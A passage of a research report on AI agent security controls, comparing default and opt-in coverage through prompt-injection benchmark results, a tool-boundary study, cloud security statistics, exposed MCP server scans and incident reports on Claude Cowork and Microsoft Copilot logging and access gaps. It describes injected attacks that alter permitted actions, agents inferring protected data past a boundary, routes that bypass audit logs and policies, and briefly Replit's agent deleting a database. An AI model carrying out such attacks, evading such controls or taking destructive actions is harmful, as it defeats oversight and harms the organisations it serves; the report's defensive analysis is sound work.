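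The allowlist checked every tool call on both AgentDojo and Toolathlon, but it blocked far fewer attacks on Toolathlon. An allowlist can stop an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. Many AgentDojo attacks need such a tool, but most Toolathlon attacks can be carried out with tools the task already requires. A company could therefore extend an allowlist to all its agents and still be exposed to most attacks like those in Toolathlon.

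Of the attacks that Sapien itself failed to block on Toolathlon, 84% altered the content of an action the agent was allowed to take. One such attack changes a job candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent is supposed to write that file, and a rule about tools and file names can't check whether the summary is true.

The stateful policy blocked 64.6% of Toolathlon attacks and the allowlist blocked 32.4%, so if attacks fell evenly across a company's agents, a stateful policy covering half of them would block about as many as an allowlist covering all of them. But real attackers may target the uncovered agents if they can find them, and no policy would block those attacks.

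Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as an agent without a policy, coming within 4% on the full set of Toolathlon tasks. It averaged 679 seconds per task, compared with 548 for the agent without a policy, mainly because it had to write the policy first.

### Redpanda's test of a tool boundary

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a control placed between the agent and the systems it uses. The control can refuse a call, narrow a request for data, or remove sensitive parts of the response before the agent sees them. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system.

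They ran 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. In the main comparison, agents received the same six written rules about handling data, with or without the boundary. The outcome was "deterministic trace failure", which meant that at least one of three things happened:

- Protected data entered the agent's context, the text available to its model.
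- An exact protected value appeared in the final answer.
- A forbidden change took effect in the simulated system.

The rate of these failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The main estimate of the drop is smaller, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It weights each group of related scenarios equally, so that scenarios with many similar tasks don't dominate the result.

Written rules alone achieved much less, even though every agent in the comparison received them. They cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the agent's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. Agents often received the data but left it out of the answer. A reviewing model that checked only the agent's messages had the same limitation, because it ran after the tools had returned data or made changes.

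Another part of the study separates reach from protection more clearly. The researchers kept the same boundary, tasks and agent, and added rules in stages:

| Rules at the boundary | Trials without a trace failure |
|---|---|
| Control over calls and records | 46.7% |
| Also removing sensitive fields | 69.4% |
| Also masking whole values and limiting changes | 88.6% |
| Also masking sensitive text within a field | 100% |

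The boundary handled every call at each stage, so an inventory of covered tools would have looked the same in all four rows. But with only the first set of rules, the boundary could refuse access to a whole customer record and could not hide a private note inside a record it allowed.

The boundary also made some tasks impossible. One model judged 79.1% of requests fulfilled without the boundary and 60.9% with it. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy should intervene, so these figures don't estimate how often the system would block ordinary work. Of the 71 tasks, the policy was meant to deny ten, hold two for a decision, and let only five through unchanged.

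Some protected information leaked even though every call passed through the boundary, because the agent could infer it without seeing it. In four trials, the agent worked out an exact email address from a visible name and the company's usual format. In another, it searched a hidden email field for different words and learned part of the contents from the number of matches.

The design limits new agents by default. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and any call the policy doesn't permit fails. An agent can also have its own policy, which can only add restrictions. Without one, it has only the owner's limits, which may be looser than its job requires.

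New tools take more work because somebody has to translate each tool's actions and data fields into terms the policy can use, and the policy won't cover any that are left out. Few tools describe their output well enough to help. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the structure of what they return. An enforcement point can therefore receive a new tool's output on its first day without any rule that recognises the sensitive part.

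### A safety document for every agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when every agent in a team receives the same safety document. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. In one arrangement, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and shared them with all the coding agents.

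The document reached every coding agent but helped only modestly. Across five Claude models, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught to about 15 percentage points above an ordinary team's, though results varied between models. An agent working alone did about 24 points better than the ordinary team. The document did not make agents more likely to test the finished program or discover that the program was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

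The most reliable arrangement, with a gain of about 32 points, combined the document with a designated safety lead, an agent with authority to test the whole program and change any part of it. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help. The study used only Claude models, so other models may respond differently to such a document.

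The result matters for companies that give their agents rules in a shared text file. Wang and colleagues found such files in several products, including Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` and Cursor's rules files. Every new agent that loads the file receives the rules, but the file can't stop an agent that ignores them.

### What deny by default leaves exposed

Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent asking a service for permission has to send it some details of the proposed action. A service that refuses every unapproved action can still receive more data than it needs, because deny by default doesn't limit how much the agent discloses in its request.

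Suppose Bramley's agents need permission to send emails, and the rule depends only on the recipient, so the service doesn't need the text of the message. If an administrator reclassifies the text so that rules can use it, the agents will start sending customers' letters to the service as well. No request fails, so nobody has an obvious reason to notice.

Default coverage makes this setting more important, because every new agent then sends its requests to the same service. Actions that nobody has defined are a particular problem, because nobody has decided which of their details are sensitive. Oswal and Cadeddu's system records only the names of those details, such as "recipient" or "amount", and its table has no column for their values.

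## Measurements of deployed systems before and after a default changed

Google, Microsoft and AWS each offered protections as an option for years and then began switching them on for customers. Figures from these changes are the closest thing to a direct comparison of default and opt-in coverage. The protections cover sign-ins, storage and virtual machines, so the figures apply to AI agents only by analogy.

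### Second sign-in checks at Google and Microsoft

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a tap on a phone. Google calls its version two-step verification and began enrolling people automatically in 2021. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people, and account compromises among them had fallen by 50%.

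9to5Google (2022) quotes Google as comparing enrolled users with "those not enrolled", although Kim's wording suggests a comparison of the same people before and after. The two groups probably differed from the start, because Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably configured, as HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports. People who keep their settings up to date may also choose better passwords, in which case attackers would have broken into fewer of their accounts anyway. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* reports that Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the 50% figure.

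Microsoft has clearer figures on MFA use while it was optional. When the company first offered MFA to all its Office customers, fewer than 2% of monthly active users used it, according to Miller (2025). *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) describes years of "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops", yet by January 2020, on the most optimistic measure, about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered MFA.

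Over the same period, Microsoft imposed a minimum standard on consumer accounts, such as those for Xbox and Hotmail. Between 2014 and 2019, the compromise rate for these accounts fell to about a sixth of its earlier level, which Weinert credits to extra checks on risky sign-ins. Account retention rose by more than 10%, so the requirement doesn't seem to have driven people away. Other security work during those five years could explain part of the fall in compromises.

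In October 2019, Microsoft introduced "security defaults" for new tenants (a tenant is one organisation's space in Microsoft's cloud identity service). The defaults require everyone in the organisation to register for multi-factor authentication (MFA), and they block older sign-in methods that can't use it. By January 2020, Microsoft had switched them on for more than 60,000 new tenants, and more than 5,000 other tenants had opted in. A few hundred, around 1%, had opted out, most of them to use Conditional Access, a more flexible set of rules. The opt-out figure covers less than three months, so it misses anyone who opted out later.

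By May 2022, the defaults protected more than 30 million organisations. Weinert (2022) reports in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that these organisations suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's tenants overall. The overall figure included the protected tenants, so the gap between protected and unprotected tenants must have been wider than 80%. But many of the protected tenants were new and some were only trials, so attackers had had less time to collect their email addresses and may have found less worth stealing.

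Weinert also states that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA. To estimate how well MFA works, this figure must be compared with the share of all accounts that lack MFA. If that share is 91%, about 91% of hacked accounts would lack MFA even if it did nothing. Of every 1,000 hacked accounts, one comes from the 9% with MFA and 999 come from the other 91%, so an account with MFA has about 1% of the risk of an account without it.

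The 99% reduction comes largely from people and organisations that chose MFA, who were probably more careful in other ways. The 50% and 80% reductions come from groups that the provider mostly enrolled, so they are a better guide to the effect of automatic enrolment. Enrolment can also take effect slowly. Until July 2024, Microsoft gave users 14 days to register for MFA. When it removed this grace period, it explained that attackers could compromise accounts during those 14 days.

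### Storage buckets and machine credentials on AWS

Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, publishes figures on how its customers configure their cloud systems. Two of its data series include figures from before and after AWS changed a default.

The first concerns S3, an AWS service that stores files in "buckets". Buckets are private by default, but customers sometimes make them public by mistake. In 2018, AWS introduced a block that keeps a bucket private even if another setting would make it public. Customers could turn it on for one bucket or a whole account. Since April 2023, AWS has turned it on for every new bucket.

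The second concerns the metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on an AWS virtual machine (an "instance"). Attackers can sometimes trick a web application into fetching those credentials for them. Version 2 of the service, released in 2019, makes this much harder, but only if the instance is set to reject requests in the old format. Customers originally had to turn on this setting for each instance. In late 2022, AWS let machine images include the setting and turned it on in one popular image, Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024, it added an option to enforce version 2 on all future instances in a region.

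The figures below come from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) and the 2023 and 2024 editions of its *State of Cloud Security*.

| Data from | S3 buckets with the block | S3 buckets open to the public | Instances enforcing version 2 | Recently launched instances | Instances over a year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 52% | about 2%, on a different definition | 7% | not given | not given |
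| Autumn 2023 | 72% | 1.5% | 21% | 31% | 13% |
| September 2024 | 79% | 1.48% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

The share of buckets with the block rose by 20 percentage points in the year when AWS changed the default, but the default probably doesn't explain all of the rise. If every bucket created after April 2023 had the block and older buckets stayed at 52%, buckets less than about six months old would have had to make up 42% of the total for the overall share to reach 72%. That could happen among fast-growing customers, but it seems more likely that some customers also turned on the block for old buckets, as Datadog suggests, citing growing awareness and well-publicised breaches.

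Between 2023 and 2024, the share of buckets with the block rose by another 7 percentage points, but the share that were public hardly changed. Most buckets were never going to become public, so blocking them could prevent future mistakes without reducing the public share. Some of the remaining public buckets may be open on purpose, for example to serve website images. A rise in coverage therefore doesn't show how much harm a control has prevented.

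Microsoft made a similar change to Azure's storage service in November 2023, and the share of public containers (Azure's equivalent of buckets) fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. The change in coverage is unclear because Datadog gives the 2023 figure as both "two out of five" and 21%. Coverage was 42% in 2024, so it either barely changed or doubled, depending on which 2023 figure is correct.

Customers did little to enforce version 2 of the metadata service when doing so was optional. Three years after its release, 93% of instances didn't enforce it, which Datadog attributed to a lack of secure defaults. In 2024, 70% of instances had used only version 2 during the previous two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. At least 38% could therefore probably have enforced it without disruption, so fear of breaking applications can't explain most of the failure to enforce it. However, a two-week check would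 miss a program that runs once a month and still needs version 1.

Customers may also be more willing to turn on a protection once than to repeat the step for every machine. They could apply the S3 block to a whole account, including future buckets, but originally had to change the metadata setting on each instance. While both protections were optional, 52% of buckets had the block and 7% of instances enforced version 2. The gap fits this explanation, though the two protections also differ in other ways.

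All these figures come from Datadog's customers, and the mix of customers changed between editions. The 2022 report covered about 600 organisations that used its security product. Later editions covered thousands, and the 2024 edition added customers of its other products. In 2023, Datadog warned that its sample probably looked better than average, since companies that buy security software tend to be more mature. Comparing new and old instances within a single year is more reliable than comparing different years, because both groups come from the same sample.

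### What a changed default leaves behind

A new default often applies only to things created after it. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) notes that AWS's default block on public access to S3 buckets doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023. By 2025, adoption of the block was levelling off. Half of all EC2 instances enforced version 2 of the instance metadata service, but older instances were less likely to do so.

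New defaults reach running systems only as customers replace old instances, which doesn't always happen quickly enough to solve the problem. In late 2023, 31% of newly launched instances enforced version 2. A year later, only 10% of instances more than a year old did. Most likely, customers had shut down many of the better-configured instances and kept the unprotected ones running.

Microsoft's change left out tenants created before October 2019. Those tenants had no protection unless they turned some on themselves, and Microsoft didn't begin extending the defaults to them until mid-2022. The extension was meant to protect another 60 million accounts, and it began with organisations that weren't using old sign-in methods or Conditional Access because it was least likely to disrupt them. Administrators could postpone it for 14 days or refuse it. Organisations with the most old software, where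 a change is most likely to break something, would therefore tend to get the protection last.

A default can also stop applying when an organisation adopts a more advanced product. Security defaults are "all or nothing" (The Register, 2020), and a company must turn them off before it can use Conditional Access. It then has to write rules that cover everything the defaults covered. If those rules list particular groups of staff, a group the company creates later has no MFA requirement until someone adds it to them.

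A new default can leave out systems that a different mechanism governs. Microsoft's security defaults require people to use MFA, but a program can sign in through an "app registration" with a secret key, without a person to complete the MFA step. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 66% of app registrations had active keys created in the past year. An organisation could therefore have MFA for all its staff while its AI agents signed in with keys that anyone who copied them could use.

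Default key settings also persist in AI services. Azure creates a long-lived key with each new Foundry resource, and 97% of organisations that use the platform leave this setting in place. Amazon Bedrock also has long-lived keys, but only 17% of organisations on Bedrock use them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Azure figure covers organisations where keys are available and the Bedrock figure covers organisations that use them.

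Customers also rarely use the mechanisms that would cover new resources automatically. Datadog found that 47% of organisations on AWS used policies attached to individual buckets to restrict access to requests from trusted accounts or networks, while 2.3% used service control policies and 0.4% used resource control policies. Only the last two types can cover accounts added later. The share of organisations running instances in the management account, where service control policies have no effect, rose from 9% to 14% in a year.

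### MCP servers and model servers open to the internet

Nobody has published a similar before-and-after measurement for AI agents, but researchers have scanned the internet for agents' tools and self-hosted models, where authentication is optional.

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, didn't require authentication. A March 2025 revision required servers that authenticate users over the web to use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application limited access to an account, but operators could still choose not to authenticate anyone. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), 89.4% of the services that Censys found reported using this revision by April 2026, but many of them operated without authentication.

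*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful estimate of how many remote MCP servers require authentication. Of the 7,973 servers studied, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The researchers found 28,715 candidates through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept those that replied as an MCP server would. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

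Other scans give shares from about a quarter to 100%, partly because they count different things.

| Scan | Date | Servers examined | What a stranger could do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Use tools without authentication | 40.55% |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 | See a list of at least one tool | 91% |
| Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | 464 in one run | Call tools without any credential | 23% |

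A server can show its list of tools to everyone and still require a password to run them, so the Censys figure is weak evidence of who can use the tools. The same limitation applies to *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg), which reports 1,862 exposed servers and a manual check of 119, all of which revealed their tools without authentication. The security company Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 servers with no authorisation controls (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

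Padilla drew on eleven sources, including lists of web certificates and directories of MCP servers, and confirmed 640 servers over four runs. The main finding was that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, though many of those could still have used a token or key. The method also excluded servers that refused to open a session without credentials, which were some of the best-protected. The 23% in the table does not treat a lack of OAuth as a lack of authentication, but it is still affected by that exclusion.

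Some owners may leave their servers open on purpose. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One company had clearly made a mistake, because its customer database was meant for internal use but anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, addresses and phone numbers. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

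The possible damage from an open server depends on its tools. Censys classed 687 services as offering control over a computer, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 had tools with names like `run_command`. Censys didn't try to use any of them. One server advertised production database settings and what looked like numerous API keys, but Censys thought it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test deployment.

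Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as evidence that developers deploy servers without a security review, although free hosting that shuts down when idle could also explain it. A security team that compares the network with its list of approved servers once a month would miss many short-lived servers.

Self-hosted language models are often open because Ollama, a popular program for running them, doesn't authenticate users by default. A stranger who reaches an unprotected copy may be able to use its processing power or delete its models. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used the search engine FOFA in April 2025 to find 320,102 public services built with 15 popular tools. Nearly half, 155,423, ran Ollama.

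The researchers recognised services by features such as page titles and port numbers, then tested only a sample of each kind for weaknesses, so the total of 320,102 isn't a count of unprotected models. Some of the 15 tools, including Jupyter Notebook, also have many uses besides language models. The Ollama count is more informative because Ollama leaves authentication for the operator to add, though some operators may have added it.

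The system that enforces controls can be exposed to the internet, as can the systems behind it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the number of LiteLLM installations visible to Censys nearly doubled over the study period. Companies use LiteLLM as a single gateway to several model providers, so it is a natural place for a filter or log that covers every model. It also holds the keys to all those providers, and attackers have been exploiting a flaw that doesn't require them to sign in. A company that sends all its model traffic through one gateway therefore has to protect it especially well.

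None of these scans can detect servers inside company networks. An internal server may be safer because a firewall keeps strangers out. It may also have weaker authentication, because its owner relies on the firewall and doesn't expect a hijacked agent to connect from inside.

### What companies say about their agents

Surveys cover internal systems, but they measure what managers believe. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article's main outside comment comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems and therefore benefits from concern about uncontrolled agents.

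In the survey, 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That would include a company that had stopped approving each calendar invitation but still approved every payment. About three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

Most respondents (84%) said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The other 51% might log nearly every action or almost none, so 51% can't be taken as the share of agents without a log. The gap between the two answers suggests that some managers would report a control as working when it covers only part of what their agents do.

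Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara suggests that limits are missing because companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. They postpone the decision until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." This is one person's view, but it fits the metadata figures, which show that customers left a protection off for years even though most machines could have used it without trouble.

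Strict approval can also encourage people to avoid the official route. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. At some organisations, a two-week experiment could wait a month for approval, and some teams stopped asking. An agent built without approval may bypass the company's controls altogether. The interviews show that some teams skip approval but not how common this is, and AWS chose whom to interview.

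### How much opt-in leaves out

Four measurements give a rough idea of how much remains unprotected when customers have to turn on a protection themselves. The one introduced here is Datadog's finding that more than a quarter of clusters on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service didn't have audit logs, which are off by default.

| Optional protection | When measured | Left without it |
|---|---|---|
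| MFA for users in organisations that use Microsoft's identity service | January 2020, about five years after launch | At least 91% of users |
| Enforcing version 2 of the AWS metadata service | September 2022, three years after launch | 93% of instances |
| S3 block on public access | October 2022, four years after launch | 48% of buckets |
| Audit logs on Amazon's managed Kubernetes | September 2024 | More than 25% of clusters |

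For planning, it is reasonable to assume that opt-in leaves about half of eligible items uncovered, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths. The low end comes from companies that already pay for monitoring, so they are more likely than most to turn on logs. The high end comes from protections that customers had to set up one machine at a time or that interrupted people's work. These figures are snapshots, so the uncovered items include some that customers would have enrolled later and some that they deliberately left out.

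The earlier count of unguarded additions assumed that people would eventually enrol 90% of what they could. If they enrolled only half and nothing else changed, opt-in would leave about 339 of the 600 additions unguarded after a year instead of 130. Microsoft's early opt-out rate of around 1% suggests that the 2% assumed for exceptions under default coverage was realistic for a protection most people can tolerate. A strict filter or permission check could easily cause more trouble than an extra sign-in step, and people would then ask for more exceptions.

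The estimate applies best to controls whose absence nobody notices. An agent without a log or an output filter is as easy to launch as a virtual machine that accepts the old metadata requests, and both will work. The finding that 40.55% of public MCP servers lacked authentication falls within the estimated range, although many of those servers were demonstrations that may not have needed it.

The uncovered share could be far below half in organisations that build agents from a shared template, because enrolling the template once would cover every agent made from it. Where agents or servers last only a few days, the share could be far above half. If a security team takes a week to enrol each new server, a server that runs for three days will never have the control, even if the team forgets none of them.

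A company can replace the estimate with its own figure by comparing one control's records with the agents actually running. It can then calculate the share covered separately for agents created in the past month and for older ones. Low coverage among new agents would suggest that they are not being enrolled or are bypassing the control, while low coverage only among older agents would suggest that a newer default never reached them.

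## Incident reports from AI platforms

Public reports about individual products are more useful than scans and surveys for learning why a particular system lacks a control. Scans and surveys count such systems but rarely show why the control is missing. Most of the reports here describe a gap that a researcher demonstrated or a vendor disclosed, with no known victim. Two involve documented harm: people made sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, and Replit's coding agent deleted a database.

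### Four ways a control can miss something

The cases fall into four classes, depending on why the control missed the agent, model or tool:

- *Never enrolled.* The control applies to a list, and nobody has added the new item to it. Sometimes only the vendor can edit the list.
- *Bypassed.* The control is supposed to cover the item, but people or agents can use a route that doesn't pass the enforcement point.
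- *Excepted by the vendor.* The vendor has taken the item out of a control that would otherwise cover it.
- *Malfunctioned.* The control covers the item and receives its requests, but a fault lets them through.

Switching from opt-in to default coverage prevents only the incidents in which nobody enrolled the agent, model or tool. Where another route bypasses the control, somebody still has to close that route or put a check on it. Customers can respond to a vendor's exception only if they know about it, and they may not discover a malfunction unless they test the control.

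### Claude Cowork and the Compliance API

Anthropic's Enterprise plan for its Claude assistant includes a Compliance API, which lets a company retrieve records of its employees' conversations with Claude for audits and legal cases. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that reads, edits and creates files in folders the user chooses. Cowork became available on the Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026).

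Anthropic's Cowork was on by default, although an organisation's owners could switch it off for everyone. Its activity did not appear in the audit logs, the Compliance API or the data exports. Anthropic's help page *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (March 2026) disclosed all three omissions and told customers who needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

A customer who read that page and left Cowork on had accepted the omission. But anyone who assumed, without reading it, that the Compliance API included everything employees did with Claude had no safeguard for the Cowork activity it left out.

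Syracuse University read Anthropic's warning. Its *Claude Cowork*, a page for staff and students last updated in February 2026, calls the missing logs the most critical concern and explains that the university had disabled Cowork for all users. So even where the missing logs did no harm, they kept people from using the product.

The university suggested Claude Code as one alternative and said it was covered by "enterprise audit infrastructure". But Anthropic didn't add transcripts of Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API until August. The university may have meant other records, such as sign-ins, but a reader could easily have concluded that someone could retrieve the sessions.

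Anthropic made Cowork generally available on 9 April. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced role-based permissions, spending limits and usage statistics, but not transcripts in the Compliance API. It also announced more detailed activity records through OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending such records to monitoring software. These records partly substituted for transcripts, but they were also opt-in. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no records until an administrator enters an address to receive them, and current versions omit the text of prompts and answers unless the administrator also turns on content capture.

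According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the Compliance API began returning transcripts of Cowork's web and mobile sessions on 3 August, and of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines on 11 August. Both were in beta until 26 August. Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, says the change "closes a gap". For desktop users on the Enterprise plan, the gap had lasted 200 days, 124 of them after the general release.

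Other Claude products had similar delays. The table combines dates from the platform notes with launch dates from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps. Claude for Excel works inside spreadsheets, and Claude in Chrome operates a web browser.

| Product | Available to Enterprise customers | Transcripts in the Compliance API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | 24 November 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 275 days |
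| Claude in Chrome | 18 December 2025 | 18 September 2026 | 274 days |
| Cowork on the desktop | 23 January 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 200 days |
| Cowork on the web and mobile | 7 July 2026 at the earliest | 3 August 2026 | 27 days at most |

The last delay may have been shorter, because Anthropic started the web and mobile release with individual subscribers on its Max plan. The pattern suggests that the Compliance API covers a list of products, which Anthropic extends one at a time. The desktop version of Cowork therefore belongs in the never-enrolled class, but no customer could have enrolled it before August.

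Published accounts of coverage go out of date quickly. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from a security company, says that the Compliance API doesn't cover Claude Tag, which lets staff assign work to Claude in Slack. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* now lists Claude Tag as covered.

The August repair did not recover older records. Sessions that ended before capture began for an organisation don't appear in the Compliance API, so an investigator can't use it to look up what Cowork did in March. Sessions on users' machines are captured only if the customer has turned on the Compliance API. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can do this, according to Anthropic's setup guide. An Enterprise customer that has never turned it on still has no transcripts of those sessions.

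The main problem was that Cowork was on by default but the log did not cover it. Anthropic could have avoided this by keeping Cowork off until an owner enabled it. It now does this for organisations that have enabled HIPAA settings, which are for handling health information under US law. Anthropic also keeps Cowork's cloud sessions off by default on Enterprise plans. Somebody then has to turn the agent on, and can check the logs first.

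### Routes that Anthropic's controls still miss

The Compliance API still doesn't cover several ways of running Claude Code. Suppose a developer at Bramley Freight, now an Enterprise customer with the Compliance API turned on, runs Claude Code on a laptop. Bramley can retrieve the session if the developer signs in with the company's Enterprise account, but not if the developer uses a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's service for people building their own applications, or connects through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Bramley also can't retrieve sessions that run on Claude Code's own cloud machines.

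The developer could be doing the same work with the same model in each case. These are bypasses because changing the sign-in or machine moves the session to where Anthropic doesn't record it. Bramley would have to look for a record in the other cloud provider's logs or set up its own monitoring. Even when the Compliance API covers a session, the transcript shows only what passed between Claude and the user's machine. If a program that Claude started then changed other files without reporting back, the transcript wouldn't include those changes.

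Cowork's network limit also has exclusions. In March 2026 Anthropic warned on a help page that an organisation's network permissions didn't apply to the web search tool. The page now also lists web fetch, which reads individual web pages, and MCP servers, including Claude in Chrome. Web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers, which is probably why a limit on Cowork's own connections doesn't affect it. If Bramley allowed Cowork to contact only five approved sites, an employee could still have it read a sixth through search. GitHub's firewall for its coding agent also doesn't cover MCP servers.

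### The "No users" setting in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, comes with ready-made agents, and employees can build more. An administrator can give access to agents to everyone, to chosen people or to nobody. The last setting, "No users", appears to be strict and to cover new agents by default, since it names no particular agents. Several reports from 2025 describe people using or building agents after an administrator had restricted access.

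Accounts of the most serious problem differ on whether users bypassed a restriction or Microsoft's system failed to apply it. NCC-CSIRT's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from the Nigerian communications regulator's security team, describes people getting around a "Data Access" restriction after Microsoft released 107 agents in May 2025. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reports that Microsoft's system ignored a policy called `NoUsersCanAccessAgent`. Employees could still install some agents, and administrators had to disable each one with a separate command.

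Berkowitz, in *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, explains the flaw differently. The administrator's rules applied to the interfaces for managing agents but not to Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to access Microsoft 365. Any signed-in employee could therefore use Graph to list the organisation's agents, including private ones, and send them prompts. Berkowitz adds that the flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft fixed it by August 2025. Digital Watch doesn't mention a fix.

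If Berkowitz is right, this was a bypass, because requests through Graph avoided the check. Digital Watch's account makes a malfunction more likely, since it says the policy existed but Microsoft's system didn't apply it. The two may be describing separate faults. Berkowitz's account is more specific, but its source is a news site, GBHackers. Neither report quotes Microsoft, names the person who found the flaw, or says that anyone misused an agent. The reports are reasonable evidence that something went wrong, but poor evidence of the cause.

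The newsletter copilotatwork, in *We thought agents were off. Licensing proved us wrong*, reports that the "No users" setting hid the tool for building agents inside Copilot and Teams, but employees could still build agents on the Copilot Studio website. A Copilot licence is a bundle of "service plans", each of which unlocks a feature, and the plan for Copilot Studio was still active. The newsletter stresses that this bypass was the normal result of how Microsoft licenses its products, not a bug.

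New service plans are also on by default. The newsletter's writer and colleagues responded with a daily script that turns off any active plan not on an approved list. This in effect changes the access default for new features from allow to deny, though a feature can be available for up to a day before the script runs.

### Researcher and Analyst

In *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), a notice published on 12 November, Microsoft announced that two of its own Copilot agents, Researcher and Analyst, would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence even if an administrator had disabled agents. The change began on 15 December. Microsoft described the two agents as part of Copilot's core experience and said the change reflected customer feedback.

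This is a clear vendor exception. The "No users" setting stopped applying to these two agents, even though the administrators who had chosen it changed nothing. Customers had 33 days' notice, though some may not have seen it. Microsoft wrote in its compliance section that it had identified no considerations, but a company that had promised to keep agents off until it finished a risk review might have considered the change a compliance issue.

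With "No users" selected, Researcher and Analyst disappear from Copilot's side menu, and people can't call them by typing their names after an @ sign, but both remain available through the tools menu. An administrator who checked only the side menu could easily think that the setting still worked.

Topedia's *Explained for Copilot Agents* describes an administrator's attempt to restrict the same agents to particular people. When Microsoft released the agents in mid-2025, administrators could choose who had access. Microsoft later disabled those options. The blog's author thought this was a bug for several months, until Microsoft Support said it was intentional. Microsoft's documentation, as the blog quotes it, is hard to interpret because it says the agents obey all the governance features for agents but "will not fall under any agent-related settings".

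Administrators can still block each agent individually for the whole organisation, but they then have to maintain a list of blocked agents instead of relying on one rule that covers them all. If Microsoft makes a third agent part of the core experience, administrators will have to find out and block that one too.

Microsoft says that in March 2025 it also stopped letting administrators use PowerShell, its command-line tool, to exempt agents from the policies that control how agents use company data. If an agent violates one of these policies, users see an error and can't use the agent until somebody fixes it.

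### A default sharing policy for new Copilot agents

Microsoft's controls on sharing agents have moved towards applying by default. Microsoft (2025) announced a setting to control who could create links sharing an employee's agent with the whole organisation. The setting arrived in October, but Topedia's *Admins can now restrict who can share Copilot Studio Lite agents* (2025) notes that everyone with access to agents could still create these links unless an administrator changed it. Employees could share agents with named colleagues regardless of the setting.

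Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents* describes a broader policy, which Microsoft documented on 22 May 2026. An administrator chooses whether employees may share agents with anyone in the organisation, only with particular people or groups, or not at all. The choice applies to every new agent without anyone having to register it. However, the policy restricts sharing only if the administrator chooses a strict option.

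Employees can also bypass the policy by packing an agent into a ZIP file and giving it to a colleague, who loads it into Teams. A company that has blocked all sharing would need a separate control on loading such files. Sharing an agent with specific people automatically gives them access to its files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, so a mistake can expose documents as well as the agent.

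### ServiceNow agents and Google keys

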